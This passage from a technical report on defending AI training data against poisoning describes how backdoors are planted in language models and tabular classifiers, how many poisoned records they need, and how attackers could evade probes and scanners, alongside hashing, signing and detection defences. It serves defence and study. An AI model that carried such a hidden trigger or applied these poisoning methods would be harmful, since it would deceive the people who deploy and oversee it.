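These backdoors were simple, and further training on clean data weakened them. In one test, 50 to 100 examples of the opposite behaviour made the German backdoor much less reliable. But a company unaware of the backdoor would not know which examples to write.

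For the recruitment company, 250 poisoned applications would be 0.0125% of its 2 million. An attacker who needed 1% would have to supply 20,000 applications, and few outsiders could do that unnoticed. If 250 are enough, a vendor who delivers a single batch of 5,000 can poison the model by tampering with one application in 20. The company then gains little protection from keeping each supplier's share small or from collecting more honest data. Quality limits written as percentages are also risky, because a contract that tolerates 1% bad records permits 250 of them in a batch of 25,000.

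### False information without a trigger

An attacker may want a model to give all its users wrong answers about one subject. In a study published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025, Alber and colleagues put medical misinformation into the Pile, a public collection of text for training language models. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* reports that 2,000 false articles about vaccines led to 4.8% more harmful content. The articles replaced one million of 100 billion tokens (0.001%), the fragments of words that a language model reads. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a later review, the increase was in answers to adversarial prompts, questions written to draw out harmful replies.

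That effect is weak compared with what Souly and colleagues achieved with an eighth as many documents, though the two studies measured different things. One likely reason is that the training text also contained accurate articles about vaccines, which counteracted the poisoned documents, whereas no existing text counteracts a new trigger.

NYU Langone, the medical centre where members of the team work, reports that the most popular open benchmarks for medical language models did not detect the poisoned models. An attack can therefore get past a test without a trigger if the test has few questions on the subject the attacker chose.

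### More clean data can strengthen a backdoor

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that adding clean data can make poisoned data more effective. They told a language model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words. When they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on these lists alone, it never answered in German. They then added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the instruction. After training on the mixture, the model answered Michael in German 72% of the time and never answered anyone else in German.

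Longer training does not explain this, because the model still never answered in German after training on the 5,000 lists alone for as many steps. Even after training on 20 times as many poisoned lists and no clean ones, it answered in German at most 4% of the time.

Clarke and colleagues saw a similar effect in a small image classifier. They took 500 images of the handwritten digits 0 to 4, put a white patch in the corner of each and labelled them all "7". The classifier soon classified nearly all patched images of 0 to 4 as 7. It made the same mistake with only 9.8% of patched images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, which were not in the poisoned data. Adding 9,000 clean images of 0 to 4 raised the error rate on those digits to 60.5%. Adding 9,000 clean images of the other digits lowered it to 6.2%, so clean data helped the mistake spread only when it resembled the poisoned data.

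The explanation they propose is statistical. In the poisoned lists, the name Michael always occurs together with the task of listing numbers, so the training program cannot tell which of them goes with German. It links German mainly to the task, which is the more prominent feature. The clean lists show the same task without German, and that leaves the name. They express the strength of the backdoor, L, as

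L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + qn))

where p is the number of poisoned examples and n the number of clean ones. The value of q runs from 0, if the clean examples are unrelated to the poisoned ones, to 1, if they are the same kind of task. The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. With the values they chose for illustration (a = 50, c = 1,500), 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L = 0.03. With 100,000 similar clean examples, L rises to 0.76.

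L cannot exceed 1/(1 + c/p) however much clean data one adds, so the number of poisoned examples limits how high L can go. This agrees with another of their results, that the German backdoor needed about 500 poisoned lists even alongside 100,000 clean ones.

The recruitment company's genuine applications would supply this contrast, because they are the same kind of record as a vendor's fakes but lack the trigger. If the company fine-tuned a trial model on only a suspicious batch, that model might behave normally even though the full model had a backdoor.

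The effect is less certain to survive at the company's scale. Clarke and colleagues found that the backdoor weakened again under very heavy dilution, once each training batch (the group of examples used for a single adjustment to the model) contained fewer than one poisoned example on average. If the company used batches of 32, 250 poisoned applications would appear in only about one batch in 250. Clarke and colleagues also cite a 2023 experiment by Rando and Tramèr on human preference ratings, which developers use to train chatbots. A backdoor that worked on all kinds of requests needed about 5% of the ratings to be poisoned. However, the gibberish backdoors studied by Souly and colleagues survived far heavier dilution than the company's data would provide. The company's risk probably depends on the behaviour the attacker wants and on the training settings, and the company can control only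 the settings.

### Tables and smaller classifiers

Many high-risk systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness, work from tables with one row per person. XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, is a common choice for such data. *CatBack* (Tajalli, Koffas and Picek, 2025) planted backdoors in XGBoost and three kinds of neural network, using five data sets that included census records on income, a bank's marketing data and credit card transactions. With 1% of the records poisoned, the attack worked more than 90% of the time in most cases. For XGBoost on the census data, it worked at least 98.5% of the time, and accuracy on ordinary records stayed at about 85%, the same as for a clean model.

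They also tested Google's AutoML, a managed service that chooses and trains a model for the customer. With 2% of the records poisoned, the backdoor worked at least about 97% of the time on all five data sets, and the service gave no warning. Accuracy on the census data fell only from 87.3% to 87.2%, so a customer would have had no obvious reason to investigate.

About 26,000 census records went into training, so 1% was about 260 records. That is close to the 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' study, but Tajalli and colleagues fixed the percentage and did not test whether the same number would work in a larger table. For a table of 2 million rows, an attacker might need a few hundred records if the number matters, or 20,000 if the share matters. At 1%, the attack did worst on the two smallest data sets and worked almost every time on most of the larger ones. This is only weak evidence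 that the number matters, because the data sets also differ in other ways.

A small classifier may need more poisoned data than a language model. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* reports that, among 24 language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, larger models are significantly more susceptible to poisoning. If this trend extends to much smaller models, a classifier with a few thousand parameters should be harder to poison with a handful of records. XGBoost also adds a rule to a tree only if the rule improves the fit by a minimum amount, which depends on the engineer's settings. But a classifier has less to learn, because it only has to change a "no" to a "yes" rather than start writing in German.

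The triggers available to an attacker also depend on the form of the input. Any odd phrase in a CV can serve as a trigger if a language model processes the whole document, but for a classifier that receives only exam grades and years of experience, the attacker has to build the trigger from values in those columns. The attacker must later get the same values into a real application. An applicant can lie about years of experience, but would find it harder to fake the score on a test that the employer runs. Tajalli and colleagues let their attacker change any column, so their success rates may be too high for systems that take some values from reliable sources.

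### Which attacks need access to the host's storage?

An attacker can add records to a training set without accessing the host's systems. The simplest way is to sell or give the company poisoned data, which its staff then upload. The attacker could also send fake applications to the employers. That is harder because the employers determine the labels by deciding who gets an interview, so the fakes would have to be good enough to get the label the attacker wants.

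Text and images from the web can already be poisoned when they are collected. Carlini and colleagues described how an attacker could buy expired domains and also how one could poison data sets built from Wikipedia. Wikipedia made its downloadable copies on a predictable schedule, so a false edit made just before a copy could stay in the data set even if volunteers removed it from the site minutes later. Six of the ten data sets they studied have since adopted the hash checks they recommended for detecting changed content at web links.

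In 2023, Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a web-scale data set. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) has since documented propaganda entering such data through ordinary collection. By November 2025, Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers train on, held about 40,000 items from the English-language site of the pro-Russian Pravda network. This is a tiny share of the archive's billions of pages, but 160 times the number of documents that Souly and colleagues needed. The two figures are not fully comparable, because Souly and colleagues' documents all taught one trigger. Finding the Pravda pages in the archive also does not prove that they changed any model. Still, the recruitment company did not train its base model and cannot easily tell what web text was used to train it. If that text was poisoned, the company would face what the Act calls model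 poisoning even before it uploaded any applications.

To change records that the company has already collected, for example by flipping labels, an attacker needs an account that can write to the files or control of the machines that store them. A labelling firm already has such access. The main attack in *CatBack* also assumes access to the whole training set, because the attacker designs the trigger to suit the data. A partial copy is often enough, though. When Tajalli and colleagues gave the attacker only a tenth of the data, the backdoor in XGBoost still worked 95% of the time on the census records and 83% of the time on the bank's. Someone who steals part of a data set may therefore learn enough to poison the rest through a later delivery, without permission to change stored files.

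## How can tampering with stored data sets be prevented, noticed and undone?

A company can prevent much tampering by limiting who can write to its data. It can notice the rest by comparing hashes, and undo the changes by restoring an older copy. A valid signature shows that the data have not changed since the company approved them, but they could already have been unsound.

### Before the company accepts the data

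New data should first go into quarantine, a separate storage area that the training program cannot read. Suppose a vendor delivers 5,000 applications to the recruitment company. Staff check that the delivery came from the vendor's account and matches an order, and ask the vendor which employers the applications came from. They can then ask each employer how many applications it supplied. If an employer supplied 1,200 and the delivery contains 1,260 under its name, somebody has added 60.

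The vendor should also send a signed manifest listing every file in the delivery with its hash. The company recomputes the hashes and checks the signature with a public key it obtained from the vendor earlier through a separate channel. If the key arrives in the same email as the files, an attacker who replaced the files could have replaced the key too. For data sets of web links, the NSA recommends that the publisher attach a hash to each item and that the downloader discard any item that does not match its hash.

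This stops anyone who alters the data in transit, but not a dishonest vendor who signs 250 poisoned applications along with 4,750 genuine ones, or an honest vendor who bought the poisoned applications from somebody else. The NSA suggests that buyers require vendors to formally certify that the data contain no known compromised material. Such a certificate may help the company sue a vendor who lied, but it does not rule out poisoned records that the vendor has not noticed, so someone has to examine the records to find them.

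Once staff accept the batch, an authorised person should sign it with the company's own key. Later checks all refer back to this signature.

### In storage

Under the principle of least privilege, each account gets only the access its task requires. The training program can read the approved data but cannot write to them. The labelling firm can put a file of labels into quarantine, but cannot edit the applications or place labels directly in the approved set. Someone who steals the firm's password can still submit false labels, but these must pass the same checks as any others.

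Engineers need wider access, so the company should require a second person to review and sign each change an engineer proposes. This rule is meant for cases like the one mentioned in *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025), in which an intern at ByteDance sabotaged the company's internal models. The rule fails if the engineer can reset the reviewer's password. It also fails if the reviewer signs 30,000 changes without looking, so the software should summarise them. If an engineer describes a change as a spelling correction but the summary shows 500 labels going from "reject" to "interview", the reviewer has a reason to question it.

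Versioned storage keeps the old copy of a file whenever someone saves a new one. An attacker with enough rights may be able to delete the old copies. Write-once storage prevents this by locking each file against changes and deletion until a date the tenant sets, although the tenant's own administrator can lift some of these locks. Even a lock that nobody can lift does not stop an attacker from adding a false new version. A training program that always loads the latest version would then use the false one, so its settings should name an approved version by its hash.

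Write-once storage can conflict with duties to delete. The company must erase its sensitive bias-test data once it has corrected the bias, and applicants may have a right to erasure under the GDPR. The storage lock should therefore expire before the company has to delete the data. Alternatively, the company can encrypt each application under its own key and destroy the key when the application must be erased.

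The company also needs a log of who changed what. In an append-only log, programs can add entries but not edit them. Each entry can include the hash of the previous one, so that anyone who rewrites an old entry must also recompute the hashes in all later entries. An attacker who controls the log can do that, or can delete the last few entries, leaving a shorter log that looks valid. To detect either change, the company needs a copy of the latest hash somewhere else.

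### How a hash tree works

A single hash of the whole data set reveals that something has changed but not where. A hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, can show which record it was. A program builds one in three steps:

1. It hashes each record. In the design of *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), this hash covers the record's identifier, its label and the hashes of its files, so a flipped label changes the result even if the file stays the same.
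2. It puts the hashes in pairs, joins each pair and hashes the result. If one is left over, it gets a filler as its partner.
3. It repeats the second step on the new, shorter list until only one hash remains. This is the root.

With 2 million applications, the first round of pairing reduces 2,000,000 hashes to 1,000,000, the second leaves 500,000, and so on. Two hashes remain after 20 rounds, and the 21st round combines them into the root, so the tree has 21 levels above the record hashes. In general, the number of levels is the base-2 logarithm of the number of records, rounded up, and log₂(2,000,000) is about 20.9. The common hash function SHA-256 produces 32 bytes for an input of any length, so the whole tree of about 4 million hashes takes up 128 megabytes. The company signs only the 32-byte root.

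If an authority asks whether a particular application was in the training set, the company sends the application with its label and the 21 hashes needed to recompute the root, starting with its neighbour's hash, then the hash of the neighbouring pair, and so on up. The hashes take up 21 × 32 = 672 bytes. The authority hashes the application with its label, joins the result to the first of the 21 hashes, hashes again, and repeats this with each remaining hash. If the final result equals the signed root, the application was in the set with exactly that label, and the authority has not had to see any of the other 1,999,999 applications.

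To find an altered application, the company builds a new tree and compares it with the saved one from the root down, following the branch that differs at each level. Finding a single altered application takes 21 steps. If the company itself changes an application, it has to recompute only 22 hashes to get the new root.

The published hashes can leak a little information. Someone who has a copy of a CV and knows how the company labelled it could hash that record and look for a match, which would show that the CV is in the data set. The company can prevent this by adding a secret random number to each record before hashing it, as *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) does for a model's parameters.

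A signed list of hashes would work almost as well for a company that rereads its whole data set before every training run and never has to prove anything about individual records.

### When the training program reads the data

The check has to cover the same bytes that the program trains on. If an engineer compares the hashes two hours before training starts, an attacker can change the files in between. In *Poisoned Acoustics*, the training program checks the root hash before it loads any data and stops if the hash is wrong. Unless the files are locked, an attacker still has a short time to change them between the check and the load. It is safer to load the data into memory first, hash that copy, and train on it. If the check fails, the NSA advises the company to abort the training and audit the whole database.

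Training programs usually go through the data several times in a different order each time, and an ordinary hash depends on the order. Gan and Ghodsi avoid the problem by hashing each record as it reaches the GPU and adding the hashes together:

total = h(record 1) + h(record 2) + … (mod q)

The function h produces the hash of one record, and "mod q" keeps the total at a fixed length. The hashes can be added in any order without changing the total. The program also keeps a separate total for each supplier, so it can check each supplier's signature even when a batch mixes their records.

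The total is complete only after the last record is read, so if it is wrong, the model has already learned from the altered data, and the company must go back to a copy of the model saved before that pass. An attacker who can alter many records might also look for changes that cancel out in the sum. The total therefore has to be much longer than an ordinary hash, and the 64 bytes that Gan and Ghodsi use look short.

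They also measured how much time and storage the checks need. With batches of 32 records on an ordinary processor, checking took 41% of the time needed to load and prepare a set of images, and 76% for a set of texts. On a GPU, their program reduced these shares to 13% and 5%. The hashes and supplier names added 5% to 6.5% to the storage. Checking usually takes a much smaller share of the whole training run, which is usually far longer than the loading.

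The recruitment company could probably hash its 2 million applications without a GPU. If they average 10 kilobytes each, they total 20 gigabytes. Gan and Ghodsi report that hashing an 8.6-gigabyte language model on an ordinary processor takes up to 26 seconds, and at that speed the applications would take about a minute. The company could hardly argue that such a check was too burdensome to be appropriate under Article 15(5).

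### A record of what went into the model

After training, the company should sign a record that contains the root of the data set and the hashes of the training code, the settings, the base model and the finished model. If it later discovers that someone altered a version of the data, it can use the record to find the models trained on that version. The record would also support the account of data provenance that Annex IV requires, and help the company show an authority that it is handing over the right files.

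The signed record can still be false, because an engineer could train on altered data and enter the root of the clean set. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* makes the same point about its own training ledger, which shows that the record is intact but not that the training was correct. According to *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025), current methods cannot efficiently bind evidence about training data to the resulting model.

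In principle, someone could repeat the training and compare the results. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, however, Liu and Tsai (2026) found that outsiders cannot reliably repeat even quantisation, a much simpler step that shrinks a finished model by storing its numbers less precisely. They studied 198 of the most downloaded model collections on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. None recorded enough about the software environment for an outsider to be sure of reproducing a file exactly. For four of the collections, Liu and Tsai worked out the missing settings and reproduced seven of eight files exactly. A signature could not have replaced this test, because someone who adds a backdoor while shrinking a model can still validly sign the result.

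The company may also have signed the raw and the cleaned applications, but these signatures do not show that the cleaning program made only the intended changes. If the program always gives the same output for the same input, a second person can run it again and compare hashes. This takes far less computation than repeating the training, and the company only needs to keep the raw data, the program and its settings.

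*Atlas* (2025) takes another approach to false records: it runs the software that signs each step inside a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that the machine's operator cannot access.

### Restoring a clean version

Suppose the company discovers on 20 May that an attacker used a stolen account to flip 500 labels on 14 March. It restores the last version from before 14 March and reapplies the later changes that a reviewer has signed. This works only if the company has saved each change as a separate entry. Otherwise it must choose between losing two months of new applications and keeping the 500 false labels.

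By 20 May the last clean version is at least 67 days old. If the host keeps old versions for only 30 days, the company has no clean version to restore. Since a backdoor can go unnoticed for as long as a model is in use, the company should keep the version of the data that each model still in service was trained on, as far as its duties to delete data allow. It should store these copies under an account that its engineers do not use for daily work, so that a thief with an engineer's password cannot reach both the working data and the copies. The company should also practise restoring the copies, because a backup may turn out to be incomplete or unreadable.

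Restoring the data does not repair a model that has already learned from the altered labels. Any such model needs retraining, and until then the company can go back to one from before 14 March. Article 15(5) requires measures to "resolve" attacks where appropriate, and a provider that restored the labels but kept selling the poisoned model would not have resolved the attack.

### Tools for signing data and models

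*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format in which one signature covers a manifest of all the files that belong together, including model weights, settings and data sets. The signature is a separate file, so the company does not have to change the data. Free software already exists that signs the files with one command and checks them with another.

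The company can sign with its own keys or use Sigstore, a service that links a signature to an online identity and removes the need to manage a long-term key. According to the *Model Signing* page on PyPI, a public software catalogue, Sigstore also records each signing in an append-only log, and anyone who checks a model can verify that its entry is there. A company that does not want outsiders to see when it signs can run a private copy of the service.

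Support for data sets is newer than support for models. Google (2025) described data sets as a future extension when it announced the first stable version of the software in April 2025, and the OMS format listed them two months later. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, 2025) explored how publishers could use Sigstore to prove properties of the data sets behind their models.

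Most evidence on the adoption of signing is about models and ordinary software. NVIDIA, the largest maker of GPUs, uses the OMS format to sign each version of the models in its catalogue. Signing is still uncommon among software developers, who have had the tools for much longer. *Claimed or Attested?* (2026) examined 5.87 billion commits (saved changes to software) and found that 17.6% were signed. *Why Software Signing (Still) Matters* (2025) points out that signing requires work from both the producers who sign and the users who check. This is easier to arrange within one company, because the training program can refuse any data without a valid signature.

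The manifest should cover everything that affects the result. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through templates, the fixed text that software wraps around a user's input. Signing only the model's weights did not stop the attack, because developers often edit templates after signing. Signing and checking the whole release prevents it. For the recruitment company, the release would include the labels, the cleaning program, the training settings and the instructions that accompany each CV.

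### What the joint guidance asks of host and tenant

The NSA's joint guidance, *AI Data Security*, recommends ten practices. It does not specify who should carry them out when the data are on a host's machines, but most of them divide naturally between the host and its customer.

| Practice | What the host can supply | What only the tenant can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reliable sources and provenance | Storage for an append-only ledger | Choose sources and record where each batch came from |
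| 2. Integrity in storage and transport | Automatic checks for damaged files | Compare the data with hashes kept elsewhere |
| 3. Signed revisions | Signing software and storage for keys | Decide who may approve a change |
| 4. Trusted infrastructure | Isolated hardware and strict checks on each access request | Choose it and examine the evidence for it |
| 5. Classification and access control | Software that enforces permissions | Rank data by sensitivity and grant permissions |
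| 6. Encryption | Encrypted disks and connections | Keep the keys, if the host must not read the data |
| 7. Secure storage | Certified storage devices | Check that the certificate covers the service it rents |
| 8. Privacy-preserving techniques | Software that masks data or adds noise | Decide what to hide and how much accuracy to give up |
| 9. Secure deletion | Erasure of drives | Order the deletion and delete its own copies |
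| 10. Continuing risk assessments | An assessment of its buildings, machines and staff | An assessment of its data and its AI system |

The seventh practice depends almost entirely on the host. The guidance calls for devices that meet FIPS 140-3, a US standard for cryptographic equipment. The first depends mainly on the tenant, since a host cannot tell whether a vendor's applications are genuine. In the third and fifth, the host's software enforces the rules the tenant sets, even if they are bad. For example, if the company gives the labelling firm write access to the approved set, the host's certificates will not protect that set from tampering.

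The guidance recommends adding clean data to "outnumber" a small number of poisoned examples, but the later experiments by Souly and colleagues and by Clarke and colleagues suggest that this may not help and can even strengthen a backdoor. None of its ten practices covers backups or restoration, so a tenant that follows them may notice tampering but have no clean copy to restore.

The guidance has no legal force in the EU, and following it creates no presumption of conformity with the AI Act. A provider without harmonised standards can still use it in the technical documentation to explain why it chose its measures.

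### If the host's administrators control both the data and the log

An administrator at the host may be able to alter the labels, replace the stored hashes and rewrite the log to match. The company would then find no mismatch when it checked the files against the hashes. To detect such changes, the company can keep a copy of the hashes or the log where the administrator cannot alter it.

If the signing key is on a device in the company's office, the administrator can change the files but cannot sign the result. A key in the host's own key service gives less protection, because an administrator with enough control over that service might be able to use the key. Even without access to the key, the administrator could restore an older version of the data, whose signature is still valid.

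To notice this, the company needs to keep its own copy of the latest root and the latest log hash on its own computer, with another host or in a public log. Storing a new root every night for ten years takes only about 117 kilobytes. *Trustworthy AI LLM Scalability Risk Index (LSRI)* (2026) recommends entering the hashes of training data in an append-only log before training begins, so that nobody can change the record of the data's origin afterwards.

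The company can then check the host by downloading a random sample. For each application in the sample, the host must supply the 672-byte proof, and the company compares the outcome with its own copy of the root. If an administrator has altered 500 of the 2 million applications, the chance that a sample of n includes at least one of them is about

1 − (1 − 500/2,000,000)ⁿ

A random sample of 1,000 applications has only a 22% chance of including an altered one. Sampling 12,000, or about 120 megabytes, raises the chance to 95%. Liu and Tsai note that, for a similar check, the required sample size is inversely proportional to the number of altered items. If only 250 applications were altered, the company would therefore need to sample 24,000 for the same 95% chance, and it might as well download all 20 gigabytes occasionally instead.

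A dishonest host could still send clean copies to the company and altered ones to the training program. The check at training does not solve this, because it runs on the host's machine, where an administrator could change the checking program to always report a match. On a managed platform, the host's own software does both the checking and the training. The company has to trust the host to train on unaltered data unless it trains on its own machines or uses attestation, in which hardware gives signed evidence of the software it is running.

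### Signatures that quantum computers cannot forge

The NSA's guidance recommends signatures that resist quantum computers. ECDSA, a common type of signature that Gan and Ghodsi use, is vulnerable because a large enough quantum computer could work out the secret key from the public one. The guidance cites two NIST standards. ML-DSA relies on hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, and SLH-DSA relies only on hashes.

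The first of these has come under scrutiny since the guidance appeared. On 30 November 2026 the AI developer Anthropic published a new quantum attack on the kind of lattice that ML-DSA uses. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers, concludes that the attack falls far short of breaking the standard. Even against the smallest version of ML-DSA, it would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, and older attacks need vastly fewer. But the attack does show that scaling up the lattices in a certain way would increase security much more slowly than cryptographers had believed. The panel expects others to improve the attack soon, but does not know whether the improvements will matter in practice.

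NIST (2026) assessed the results, stated on 3 December that it remains confident in its standards, and urged organisations to adopt them faster. In Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, which run large hosting businesses, also supported faster adoption. Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that Anthropic has become slightly less sure that the mathematics of ML-DSA will hold up in the long term. It has the same doubt about ML-KEM, a related standard that protects the exchange of encryption keys.

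The NSA's advice therefore still holds, but SLH-DSA looks like the better choice for data sets. Its main disadvantage is size, since one signature can take up to about 50 kilobytes. Signing 2 million applications one by one could require 100 gigabytes, five times as much as the applications themselves. With a hash tree, the company signs only the root, so the signature's size hardly matters. The company could also sign the root with both schemes and accept the data only if both signatures are valid, in line with CIRG's advice to combine schemes with different mathematical foundations. CIRG also advises users of NIST's current standards to choose the highest security level they can support.

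Schemes that are still candidates for standardisation are a riskier choice. In July 2026 Anthropic reported an attack that halved the effective key size of HAWK, a signature scheme then in the third round of NIST's selection process.

The company has some time to make the change. An attacker can copy encrypted data today and read them once the encryption fails, but a forged signature is useful only if someone still trusts that type of signature. The risk is to old records. The company must keep its technical documentation for ten years, and someone who learns to forge its signatures in 2035 could produce a false data set that appears to date from 2027. A root that the company entered in an outside log in 2027 would expose the forgery. The company can also re-sign its old roots with a newer scheme before the old one fails. That is easier if its software lets it replace the signature scheme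 without rebuilding the rest. Otto reports that the NSA now stresses ease of replacement as much as strength.

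## Can poisoned records be found by looking at the data or the model?

Hashes and signatures don't detect applications that were already false when they arrived. To find those, the company has to examine the records or the model trained on them. Published detectors catch most of the simple backdoors in researchers' tests. But each detector relies on an assumption about the attack, and an attacker who knows the assumption can try to design an attack that violates it.

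### Examining the records

An outlier filter turns each application into a list of numbers, such as its length and the applicant's years of experience, and flags applications whose numbers are far from the rest. It can only catch poisoned records that look unusual, so it may miss fakes that a vendor makes by copying genuine applications and adding one phrase to each.

A backdoor needs the same trigger in many records, so a duplicate filter looks for repetition. *Data-centric NLP Backdoor Defense from the Lens of Memorization* (2024) describes a search for repeated words, sentence structures and writing styles. Harmless elements also recur, such as the phrase "team player", which thousands of applicants use. The method's second step is therefore to add each repeated element to ordinary records and check whether the model switches to one particular label. If the company adds "team player" to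 100 rejected CVs and the scores barely move, the phrase is harmless. If adding an odd phrase changes the result to an invitation for 90 of them, it is probably a trigger. This step needs a model that has already learned from the suspect data.

The company could also train a small model on applications it trusts and use it to predict the labels in a vendor's batch. Staff would then review the records where the prediction and the label differ. This should catch weak applicants labelled "interview" if the trusted applications are clean and cover the same kinds of job. The check misses clean-label attacks, in which the labels are correct.

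Some attacks leave nothing to find in any single record. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, collected eight fine-tuning attacks that got past ordinary content filters for this reason. They gave an AI agent the data set, the model before and after fine-tuning, and tools for testing both. The agent then rated the risk of each fine-tuning job from 0 to 10. With the threshold set to allow 1% false alarms, it caught 56.2% of the attacks, against 23.1% when it could only read the data. These figures are rough, because 1% means one false alarm in 100 audits of only five harmless models. When the threshold allowed no false alarms, the agent with all its tools caught only 6.2%. It was also looking for models that help with dangerous requests, so it might well miss a model that invites the wrong applicants to interview.

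Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, likewise found that harmful training data can pass safety screening.

Training a trial model on a suspicious batch is a better test if the company mixes in clean data. Clarke and colleagues kept the training set at 30,000 examples and found that their German backdoor worked 58.7% of the time when 30% of the data was poisoned, but never when all of it was. The company should therefore try several proportions of suspicious to clean data. It will still see the backdoor only if its test questions contain the trigger.

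### 250 poisoned records among 2 million

Suppose the company has a detector that catches 95% of poisoned applications and wrongly flags 1% of genuine ones. If 250 of its 2 million applications are poisoned, it gets these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 238 | 12 |
| Genuine | about 20,000 | about 1,980,000 |

Only about one flagged application in 85 is poisoned. For half of them to be poisoned, the detector's false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.012%. Reading all the flagged applications at three minutes each would take one person about 1,000 hours, or six months of work, and the attacker designed the fakes to look genuine. Asking the employers whether these people ever applied would be more reliable.

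The company could skip the review and discard everything the detector flags. It would lose only 1% of its data, and the 12 remaining fakes might be too few to create a backdoor, which would take about 35 according to the formula fitted by Souly and colleagues.

False alarms affect some applicants more than others. Suppose that 40,000 of the applicants, or 2%, trained abroad. Their CVs have unfamiliar school names and grades, so an outlier filter might flag 20% of them. Discarding those 8,000 would cut the group's share of the data from 2% to 1.6% and remove the people with the least familiar backgrounds. Article 10(3) requires the data to be sufficiently representative, so the company should compare the flagged applications with the rest before deleting them. Comparing them by ethnic origin would require sensitive data, which Article 4a allows the company to use only under strict conditions.

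The same detector is much more useful if the company counts alarms by supplier. A clean batch of 5,000 applications should produce about 50 false alarms, and would rarely produce more than 70 by chance. If all 250 fakes came in one such batch, it would produce about 285 alarms. The company could then set aside the whole batch, only 0.25% of its data, and question the supplier. This works less well if the attacker spreads the fakes over many suppliers, or if a supplier's applications are unusual for an innocent reason, for example because they all come from nurses.

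### Activations and influence

As a model processes text, it computes millions of intermediate numbers, called activations. A trigger that switches the model to different behaviour should produce a pattern in these activations, and engineers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to recognise it.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a test in which probes reached an AUROC above 99%, meaning that each had more than a 99% chance of scoring a randomly chosen triggered input higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Such a probe can still raise many false alarms when triggers are rare. The paper also warns that a backdoor trained to evade a known probe may not produce the signal that the probe detects.

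*LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that had a backdoor: a trigger made them continue English text in French or German. Patterns in the activations separated prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly. But these patterns did not always control the behaviour, so suppressing them may not stop the backdoor.

The company could run a probe on each new CV, but it would get its first warning only when somebody used the trigger, perhaps a year after training. False alarms would also affect real applicants. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tests a detector for models that write by filling in blanks, with a threshold meant to flag 5% of clean inputs. At that rate, an employer with 10,000 applicants a month would have to check 500 clean CVs by hand.

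If a recruiter notices an unqualified applicant with a top score, the company can look for the training records that raised that score most. Finding them exactly would require retraining the model 2 million times, leaving out a different record each time. Influence functions estimate each record's effect without retraining. *Delta-Influence* (2024) uses them to trace poisoned records and then tries to remove those records' effect from the model. The method can only start once somebody has noticed a bad output, and an attacker who uses a backdoor twice a year may never produce one that stands out.

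### Scanning a finished model

A scanner looks for a backdoor without waiting for anyone to use it. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe one that they built at Microsoft. It needs the model's files but not the training data, and works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the marker that normally opens a user's turn, and collects what the model writes under 510 different settings. Backdoored models tend to repeat poisoned examples that they have memorised.
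2. It looks for strings of characters that recur in these texts.
3. It puts each string in front of ordinary prompts and looks for three signs of a trigger: the model processes the string almost separately from the rest of the prompt, its output becomes more predictable, and the output differs from the usual one.
4. It takes the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them really changes the model's behaviour.

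The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoored models and flagged none of 13 clean ones. With so few clean models, a scanner with a 20% false-alarm rate would still flag none of them about one time in 18. All 41 backdoored models had the same backdoor, which printed a fixed hostile sentence. On a harder task, in which the trigger made the model write insecure code, the scanner found five of six backdoored models. It often needs only part of the trigger, because many backdoors also respond to fragments.

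A recruitment backdoor would change a score instead of printing a sentence, so the company would have to write its own version of the fourth step. Triggers that are not fixed phrases are even harder to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model whose backdoor responded to obsessive writing about a fictional franchise. Only one of 512 freely generated texts had anything to do with it. Bullwinkel and colleagues also acknowledge that an attacker could train a backdoor to ignore text that only nearly matches its trigger. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends the scanner as one of several defences.

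Other scanners compare the suspect model with models known to be clean. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a scanner that measures how fine-tuning changed the model's parameters. It flagged every backdoor in the tests, but also two of six clean models, because their learning rate had been a quarter of the usual one. Correcting for the overall size of the changes removed both false alarms. A company that uses such a scanner should train its own clean reference models with its own training settings, which requires some data it can trust.

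Some poisoning has no trigger. For example, an attacker might want the model to recommend a particular training course whenever it drafts a rejection letter. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) looks for such attacks by comparing the fine-tuned model's outputs with those of its base model. It first finds the three tasks, out of 141, on which the two models' predictions differ most. It then looks for words that appear in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's answers to one of those tasks and in none of the base model's.

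Sun and colleagues tested 216 poisoned models, each with 10, 30 or 50 poisoned examples among 1,000 clean ones. Detection was best where the attack worked well, and there were few false alarms. The audit will miss an attack that affects only half the letters, because that is below the 60% threshold. The auditor must also think to include rejection letters in the list of tasks.

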